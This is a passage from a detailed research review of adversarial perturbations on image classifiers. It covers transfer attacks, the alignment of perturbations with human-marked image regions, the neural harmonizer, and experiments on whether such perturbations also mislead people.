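Better attacks can also partly offset the disadvantage of a standard source model. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, combined their method with one that mixes in features from other images. From a standard ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, the targeted attack succeeded on 87.7% of images against DenseNet-121 and 81.9% against VGG-16, a little more than Springer and colleagues achieved with a slightly robust source model. Against Inception-v3, it succeeded on only 55.3%, compared with 73.1% for Springer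 and colleagues.

A simple attack can succeed often when its perturbations are made on a good source model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD on one robust Swin-B transformer succeeded against ResNet-50 on 79.0% of images and against ViT-B on 71.4%. The paper warns that comparing attack methods can be misleading when their source models differ.

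An attacker could also use several slightly robust networks together. Springer and colleagues expected this to improve transfer further, but they did not test it.

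## Attack size and human relevance across hundreds of classifiers

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley and colleagues compared 283 ImageNet classifiers and found that perturbations made on the hardest ones to fool tended to miss the parts of the image people use to recognize the object. Adversarially trained networks are also harder to fool than ordinary ones, but perturbations made on them look more like real objects.

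### Finding the smallest perturbation

Linsley and colleagues downloaded 127 convolutional networks, 123 vision transformers and 15 hybrids from TIMM, a public library. They also trained 18 networks, four with adversarial training and 14 with a method called the neural harmonizer.

They attacked every network on the same 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class. For each photograph, they used binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack made the network give a wrong label. They started with a range from 0.001 to 10 and halved it ten times, which narrowed it to a width of about 0.01. A network's perturbation tolerance is the average size of the perturbations found this way.

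At each budget, the researchers ran three steps of PGD with an L2 norm. They decided against FGSM partly because it changes every pixel by the same amount, so its perturbations can't show which parts of the image matter most. An L2 attack makes larger changes where the gradient is steeper.

### Maps of the regions people use

*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) collected the human maps through an online game, ClickMe. Players saw a labeled photograph and used the mouse to paint over the parts that best identified the object. As they painted, a neural network classified the image from the painted parts alone. Players earned more points the sooner it classified the object correctly, and the round ended after seven seconds if it had not.

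The game's 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. They favored the faces of animals, even snakes, and the fronts of vehicles. Researchers still use the maps as a benchmark, for instance in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

The ClickMe maps correlated strongly with those from an earlier game in which both partners were human, which suggests that players marked what helps people rather than just what helps the network. The researchers also flashed partly hidden images at 120 people and asked whether each showed an animal. When the researchers used ClickMe maps to choose which pixels to reveal, people reached their best accuracy with just 6% of the pixels visible. The marked regions are evidently enough for recognition, although people might also recognize the object from its other parts.

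The maps are also somewhat noisy, with an average of only 2.4 per image. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports an average rank correlation of 0.66 between the maps from two random halves of the players.

A more serious problem is that photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Fel and colleagues compared individual ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 networks and with the average of all the ClickMe maps. Only 42 of the networks matched the individual maps better than the average did. A perturbation could therefore score well just by being concentrated near the center. Linsley and colleagues do not report a similar control for their perturbations.

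### Accuracy, tolerance and alignment

More accurate networks tended to require larger perturbations to fool, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and perturbation tolerance. But the perturbations that fooled them tended to fall less on the image regions that people use to recognize objects, with a rank correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and adversarial alignment.

The most accurate network, a large transformer called EVA, classified 89.57% of ImageNet images correctly. Its tolerance was about as high as that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which were about 22 percentage points less accurate. Its alignment was −0.15, meaning that its perturbations fell mostly on the background, outside the regions people marked. MixNet-L, a much smaller convolutional network, had an accuracy of 78.98% and an alignment of 0.38.

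A likely reason is that more accurate networks rely more on parts of the image that people ignore. Fel and colleagues had already found this in gradient maps. They scored how well each network's maps agreed with people, as a percentage of how well people agreed with each other. DenseNet-121 had the best score, 38%, while the more accurate ConvNeXt scored 22%. A network can do well on ImageNet by using any pattern that predicts the label, including a typical background or a watermark, and an attack that follows the gradient will change whatever the network responds to.

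The correlations with accuracy, 0.70 and −0.53, don't by themselves prove that tolerance and alignment conflict, because the correlation between tolerance and alignment could still be anywhere from −0.98 to 0.23. When Linsley and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other, most networks were either hard to fool and had poorly aligned perturbations, or easy to fool and had moderately aligned ones. The adversarially trained networks were a partial exception, combining high tolerance with moderate alignment.

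Differences between types of network could account for much of this pattern. Transformers were significantly more tolerant than convolutional networks, and their perturbations were significantly less aligned. These differences would produce an overall trade-off even if neither group showed one on its own, and Linsley and colleagues do not give separate correlations for each group.

Architecture may not explain the difference between the groups either. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that early claims about robust transformers often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. EVA and MixNet-L also differ in size and pretraining.

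Image size also affects the comparison. Each network received the photographs at its usual input size, which is 336 by 336 pixels for EVA and 224 by 224 for many others. The same change to every pixel value has an L2 norm 1.5 times as large at EVA's size as at 224 by 224. Some of the increase in tolerance could therefore come from larger images rather than greater resistance at each pixel.

### The neural harmonizer

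Fel and colleagues designed the neural harmonizer to make a network use the same parts of an image as people do. During training, it adds a penalty for differences between the network's gradient map and the ClickMe map:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+ \right\|_2 + L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

$g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the ClickMe map for the same image. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of $N$ levels of detail, so the comparison covers both broad regions and small parts. The function $z$ rescales a map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0. $L_{\text{class}}$ is the standard classification loss, and the last term penalizes large weights $\theta_j$. The constant $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly training favors a match between the gradient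 map and the ClickMe map. Images without a ClickMe map contribute only to the classification loss.

For example, suppose the gradient has sizes of 2, 2, 2 and 10 in an image's four regions. If people marked only the fourth region, their map is 0, 0, 0 and 1. After rescaling and removing negative values, both maps become 0, 0, 0 and 1.73, so there is no penalty. If people marked only the third region instead, the distance between the maps is 2.45. The penalty depends on where the gradient is large, not on its overall size.

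Harmonizing ViT, a transformer, raised its score for agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. By contrast, networks usually became less like people as their accuracy improved.

Linsley and colleagues then attacked harmonized networks. The resulting perturbations aligned significantly more with ClickMe maps than those for any other network. In a photograph of a monkey, they distorted the face and left the rest almost untouched. The perturbations for all the other networks, including the adversarially trained ones, affected the surroundings at least as much as the object.

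A harmonized ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, about 60% of the 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, although Linsley and colleagues say that it "approached" the adversarially trained network. The harmonized network was 14 percentage points more accurate. The harmonizer's main advantage is that it improved both tolerance and alignment without the usual loss of accuracy.

The tolerances are hard to interpret because both are above 10, the stated upper limit of the search, and the pixel scale is unclear. A tolerance of 14.69 is more than 35 times the size of the average DeepFool perturbation on GoogLeNet if white has a pixel value of 1, but about a seventh of that perturbation's size if white is 255. These figures are safer for comparing networks within the paper than for comparison with results from elsewhere.

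The improvement in alignment also comes partly from the training objective itself, because PGD starts by following the input gradient, which the harmonizer has trained to be largest where people clicked. A network might learn such gradients but remain vulnerable to small perturbations elsewhere. A short gradient-based attack would miss these, making the network's tolerance seem higher than it is.

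Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) raised a similar concern in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* about seven networks whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex. They had to exclude these networks because AutoAttack would not run on them. They blamed altered or masked gradients and suggested that earlier tests might have overestimated the networks' robustness. Linsley and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, so running Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would help settle whether harmonized networks have the same problem.

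Other methods of making networks more like human vision have also improved robustness. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that training networks to match recordings of human brain activity made them more robust. The size of the gain depended on which of seven visual areas the recordings came from.

### Why this doesn't contradict the averaging results

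This trade-off does not necessarily contradict the success of averaged perturbations, which are both recognizable and strong. Linsley and colleagues compared different classifiers, while Menn and colleagues compared different ways of making perturbations for the same classifiers. Linsley and colleagues also use "strong" to mean large, not effective at a fixed size.

An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose that, in a transfer attack, classifier A gives a wrong label once a noisy perturbation reaches a size of 4 or a recognizable one reaches 2. Classifier B is harder to fool, with sizes of 12 and 6. The smallest white-box perturbation might fall mostly on the object for A and mostly on the background for B. Across the two classifiers, higher tolerance would then go with lower alignment. But the recognizable perturbation would still fool each classifier at half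 the size of the noisy one.

Adversarial alignment also depends on where a perturbation changes the image, not on whether people can recognize what the perturbation shows. For example, after the conversion to signs, the averaged perturbations change every value by the same amount. A correlation between ClickMe maps and the size of the changes would therefore be undefined, even if the pattern of signs clearly showed a frog.

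The two studies also used different kinds of attack. Linsley and colleagues attacked each classifier directly, so their perturbations could exploit patterns that only one network responds to, including patterns in the background. *Top-GAP* (2024) reports that FGSM was about equally successful on standard networks whether it changed only the object or only the background, but in the averaged perturbations, the part on the object was much stronger against unseen networks than the part on the background. Nobody appears to have measured how closely averaged perturbations match ClickMe maps, or whether averaging over only the most accurate transformers would still reveal an object.

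### Three attack steps

Three steps of PGD may be too few to find the smallest perturbation. If the gradient changes direction often, a short attack can fail at a budget where a longer one would succeed, and the search will overestimate the network's tolerance. This error could be larger for some types of network than others, which would distort the comparison. Gradient-based attacks vary enough in how close they get to the true minimum that *AttackBench* (2024) ranks them by it.

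Linsley and colleagues checked their results with the slower Carlini-Wagner attack on 50 convolutional networks, 50 transformers and 100 images. The correlation between the two attacks was 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. The finding about location therefore seems fairly secure, but the ranking by tolerance is less so, since with a correlation of 0.71 many networks could rank differently under the other attack.

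A later version of the study, *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, also makes the three-step limit less worrying, because it still found the trade-off using a standard measure of the smallest successful perturbation. Adversarial training and harmonization both improved tolerance and alignment, but only the harmonized networks kept their accuracy.

### Tests on newer classifiers

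The classifiers in *Adversarial Alignment* date from 2023 or earlier. No other group appears to have repeated both measurements on newer ones, though more recent studies have tested parts of the pattern.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared ClickMe maps with smoothed gradient maps from hundreds of networks. As accuracy rose, the match improved at first, peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and then fell steeply. The gradient maps show what affects a network's decision, but not where a successful perturbation falls.

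Evidence on networks' tolerance of attacks is mixed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 networks, including recent ones such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. A tenfold increase in the number of weights lowered the attacks' success rate by about 13 percentage points on average. But the attacks used changes that people can easily see, such as semitransparent geometric patterns, so the result may not apply to the smallest perturbations.

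Model size alone gave no useful protection against small perturbations in *Dithering Defense* (2026), which tested three sizes of DINOv2 with a budget of 3/255, or three brightness steps. Without a defense, all three models scored below 1.6% under every attack, while the largest scored about 89% on the original images. The models may still differ in how much perturbation they tolerate, since 3/255 could exceed the limits of all three. But the result is a reason to doubt Linsley and colleagues' suggestion that scale may be enough to make attacks visible and therefore harmless.

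The link between robustness and similarity to people also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Hoak and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 118 networks and compared the results with scores on 106 tests of how well each network matched brain recordings or human behavior, or performed standard vision tasks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Scores on many of the behavioral tests correlated negatively with robustness when the attack was allowed larger perturbations, but scores on tests of whether a network classifies by shape instead of texture had a strong positive correlation.

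Even networks with high robustness can disagree with people about what an image shows. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained networks classified differently. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be half because each answer matched exactly one network in the pair.

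A better test used 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult for robust networks, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

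## Whether the perturbations also affect people

Researchers usually count an attack as successful when the classifier stops giving the original label, which makes sense only if that label still fits the perturbed image. A perturbation with recognizable content could therefore seem strong partly because it has changed what the image shows.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an image's true class is hard to determine once the image no longer shows a real scene. They assume that the original label is still correct if people would choose it given unlimited time. By that standard, someone who sees an image only briefly can be wrong about it, so researchers can test whether a perturbation fools people too.

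### Images shown for under a tenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by ten frames of high-contrast random noise. People then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The researchers made the perturbations by attacking ten convolutional networks at once, changing each pixel value by at most 32 brightness steps. They gave each network an extra first layer that imitated the retina by blurring the image more toward its edges.

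A perturbation of this size is visible, so it might cause errors just by making the photograph less clear. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the photograph. The upright perturbations fooled two unseen networks on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the classes and condition, while the upside-down ones changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5%.

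People also made more errors with the upright perturbations, but the difference was much smaller. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people's error rates were on average 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the inverted ones. Only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs were less accurate with the upright perturbations.

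In another condition, neither of the labels people could choose was correct. For example, they might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog", with a budget of 40, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the target class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Poor visibility can't explain this preference, so the perturbations must have contained something that people associated with the target class.

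The effect on errors shrank but did not disappear when Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with inverted ones. The researchers accept that the upright perturbations may partly work by obscuring the details that distinguish the two animals.

### Smaller perturbations and unlimited time

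Veerabadran and colleagues then attacked six networks jointly, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. When people labeled single images, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16, so the perturbations did not mislead them the way they mislead classifiers.

To look for a weaker influence, the researchers showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. One version of an omelet might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". They asked people to choose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and more like a truck in others. A preference for the cleaner image would not lead people to the matching version in both kinds of block.

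At a perturbation budget of 2, the 389 participants chose the version predicted by the attack 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the perturbations selected it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over the four budgets, people's preference was 5 to 7 points above chance. The perturbations biased a forced choice between two nearly identical omelet images, but people would still have called both omelets.

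In three experiments, how much a perturbation affected an unseen network was only weakly correlated with how much it affected people (correlations of 0.13 to 0.29).

Visible structure seems to matter somewhat. In a further experiment with a budget of 16, people compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from transformers, and more often judged the transformers' version to be closer to the target. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges, although this correlation was also weak (0.16).

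### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those made with standard networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked four ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine labels, such as "dog", "crab" and "insect".

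Untargeted perturbations from the network with a training budget of 3 were the most disruptive. At an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original label. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had hardly any effect.

Targeted perturbations from the same robust network led people to choose the target class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, with the same limit on the change, did not raise the rate above its starting level. In follow-up tests of the untargeted attack, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the disruption doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

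An L2 norm of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 brightness steps. The norm is nearly four times that of the averaged perturbations Menn and colleagues tested on classifiers, but 20 steps is less than the 32 that Elsayed and colleagues allowed. Size alone therefore can't explain why the robust network's perturbations affected people so much more. Gaziv and colleagues also estimate that people's answers are stable under random changes of this size.

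The results fit the pattern in transfer attacks between networks. The source that produces the strongest perturbations against people differs from the one that works best against ordinary classifiers. When Springer and colleagues attacked ordinary convolutional networks, the best source had a training budget of about 0.1. Against people, a training budget of 1 was too small and 3 worked best. People may resemble highly robust networks in ignoring the fine patterns that ordinary classifiers use.

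People were harder to disrupt than robust networks. Changing their answers typically took a perturbation about twice as large as was needed to disrupt a second network trained in the same way. At some sizes, therefore, a robust network gives a wrong answer while most people still give the original label. As perturbations grow, people become more likely to give the network's new answer too.

*L-WISE* (2024) applies the same technique in the opposite direction, strengthening the correct class in a photograph so that people can identify it more easily. In one example, however, the perturbation added what looked like a second antelope in the foreground.

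Robust networks still judge some images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues designed pictures to make pairs of robust networks disagree. Each network matched people's choices on these pictures only about half the time, even when people said they were certain. Those confident answers matched the majority choice of the other participants more than 92% of the time. In a simulation, a network that shared people's judgments scored about 86% on the pictures that targeted it.

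Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only for images close to natural ones, and their generated pictures could be very different from any photograph. A robust network may therefore predict well which small changes to a photograph people will notice, but predict poorly how they will label an unfamiliar picture. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also compared standard and robust networks, using images altered in ways that barely changed a network's response. People classified the altered images more accurately when they came from a robust network.

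### Guessing the classifier's answer

People might be able to work out why a classifier gave a strange answer even when the image doesn't mislead them. Zhou and Firestone tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 people in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). Many of their images were patterns made from scratch to fool a network, rather than altered photographs. One was a golden blob that the network labeled "bagel".

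In the first experiment, people saw each of 48 patterns with two labels, the network's answer and one drawn at random from the other patterns. They guessed the network's answer correctly 74% of the time. In two later experiments, people chose from all 48 labels, either to guess the network's answer or to say what the picture looked like. In both, 88% to 90% of people matched the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuitions are a reliable guide to a classifier's errors.

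In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue that counting people who beat chance exaggerates how much they agree with the network. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing yields one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would appear to agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images for which people chose the network's label.

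| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, with all the labels (guessing the network's answer) | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
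| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered 3D objects with altered textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network was above chance throughout, but often only slightly. For the altered digits, 89% of people did better than chance, even though they matched the network on only 16% of images. All 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched it on fewer than half the images.

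How often people agreed with the network also depended on the answer options. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and chose alternative labels that shared an obvious feature with each one. The network had labeled a glowing orange curve "volcano", for instance, so the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. In that case, they had apparently been using color or shape to rule out labels that obviously didn't fit.

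Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this objection by offering the network's second choice as the alternative. But the network's confidence in its first choice was usually above 99%, so its second choice may not have seemed nearly as plausible to people.

How often people agreed with the network also depended on which images the researchers selected. Dujmović and colleagues showed people five patterns that the network had given the same label and asked which looked most and least like the labeled object. A new group then agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns chosen as most similar and below chance on those chosen as least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. People agreed with the network only at chance on static-like images that the researchers generated themselves.

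Their last experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks had confidently given the same label. When the alternative labels were close rivals, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. An adversarial image can therefore transfer across many networks without looking to people like the object named by the label. This counts against Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance in attacks that are visible and transferable.

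The controls don't show that people saw nothing in the images. Dujmović and colleagues chose rival labels that they judged to fit the visible features, so near-chance agreement means that an image suited several labels about equally well. People still did much better when the alternatives were random. Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably didn't recognize most of the images spontaneously. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but wouldn't be mistaken for one. They also doubt that people could detect the target in the usual kind of attack, which spreads very faint perturbations across a whole photograph.

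### The labeling test for averaged perturbations

The same criticisms apply only partly to the test in which people identified the objects in averaged perturbations 80.7% of the time. Menn and colleagues reported average accuracy rather than how many people beat chance, and they tested every perturbation instead of selecting the most readable ones.

A more serious concern is that the answer options may have made the task too easy. Some of the 20 classes were similar, such as the ambulance, cab and trolleybus, or the teapot and cup, but there was only one fish, one frog, one snake and one flower. Someone who saw a vague fish shape could answer "great white shark" without seeing anything that distinguishes a great white from other sharks. People might do much worse if the options were several sharks, a dolphin and a whale.

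However, guessing between similar options can't explain the whole score. If people knew the answer for some perturbations, narrowed the rest down to two options and guessed, they would still have to know the answer for about 61% of the perturbations to reach 80.7%. Agreement on Dujmović and colleagues' patterns started much lower, at 49.8% with four options, so its fall to near chance doesn't imply a similar fall here. The results suggest that people could recognize the general kind of object in most of the averaged perturbations, but the test doesn't show how precisely they could identify it.

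Repeating the test with similar classes as the options would measure that precision. Adding perturbations made from a single model would show how much of the 80.7% came from averaging.

The two kinds of test also define a correct answer differently. Zhou and Firestone gave credit for matching the network's wrong label, while Menn and colleagues gave credit for the label of the original photograph. Someone who recognizes a shark in a perturbation made from a shark photograph has not made the classifier's mistake, so the score from Menn and colleagues' test can't show whether adding the perturbation to the photograph would change what people see. Experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that it rarely would at the attack tests' budget of 0.02, about five brightness steps, but they did not test averages of separately computed perturbations.

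### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Researchers can check whether an attack has changed an image's content by asking people to label the attacked images. Asking whether people notice the change is not enough, because someone can notice a perturbation in a picture of a horse and still be sure it is a horse. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether images had been perturbed, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

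People can still classify photographs correctly after obvious changes. Zimmerli and colleagues covered photographs with geometric patterns that had been highly effective against some classifiers. Six people, choosing from ten classes without a time limit, were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. The classifiers' errors on such images were therefore real errors, because people could still recognize what the photographs showed, although six people are a small sample.

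The opposite can happen with a smaller perturbation budget and a robust classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled each of these images and rated their confidence as high or low.

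The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the four gave the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a convincing picture of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to identify.

The estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set was 90.46%. This estimate assumes people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which the researchers did not check. It also doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them, because this attack targeted the network.

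Removing the invalid images lowers the measured strength of the attack. The network was wrong on 26.3% of the attacked images before the correction and on 20.5% (1,902 of 9,273) afterward. More than a quarter of the apparent errors were on images whose original label no longer clearly applied.

The size of this correction is uncertain. Three raters from the same team are too few for a precise estimate, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to identify even before an attack. The raters also labeled the originals, and their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, so the attack clearly made the images harder to identify. But the rule for invalid images used only the labels for the attacked versions, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. The researchers also removed images only from the network's errors, which can raise its accuracy but not lower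 it.

Some images may have no single correct label. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digits near the boundaries between networks' labels and collected answers from 246 people to study images on which people disagree. When people disagree about an attacked image, the share who still give the original label would be more informative than a verdict of valid or invalid.

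A comparison between recognizable and noisy perturbations should count only the errors on images that people still label as before. This correction probably matters most for attacks on robust networks, where perturbations tend to look meaningful and part of their measured strength may come from changing what the image shows. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from a standard network hardly changed people's answers, even with a high limit on their size, so the correction should remove few of the errors those perturbations cause.
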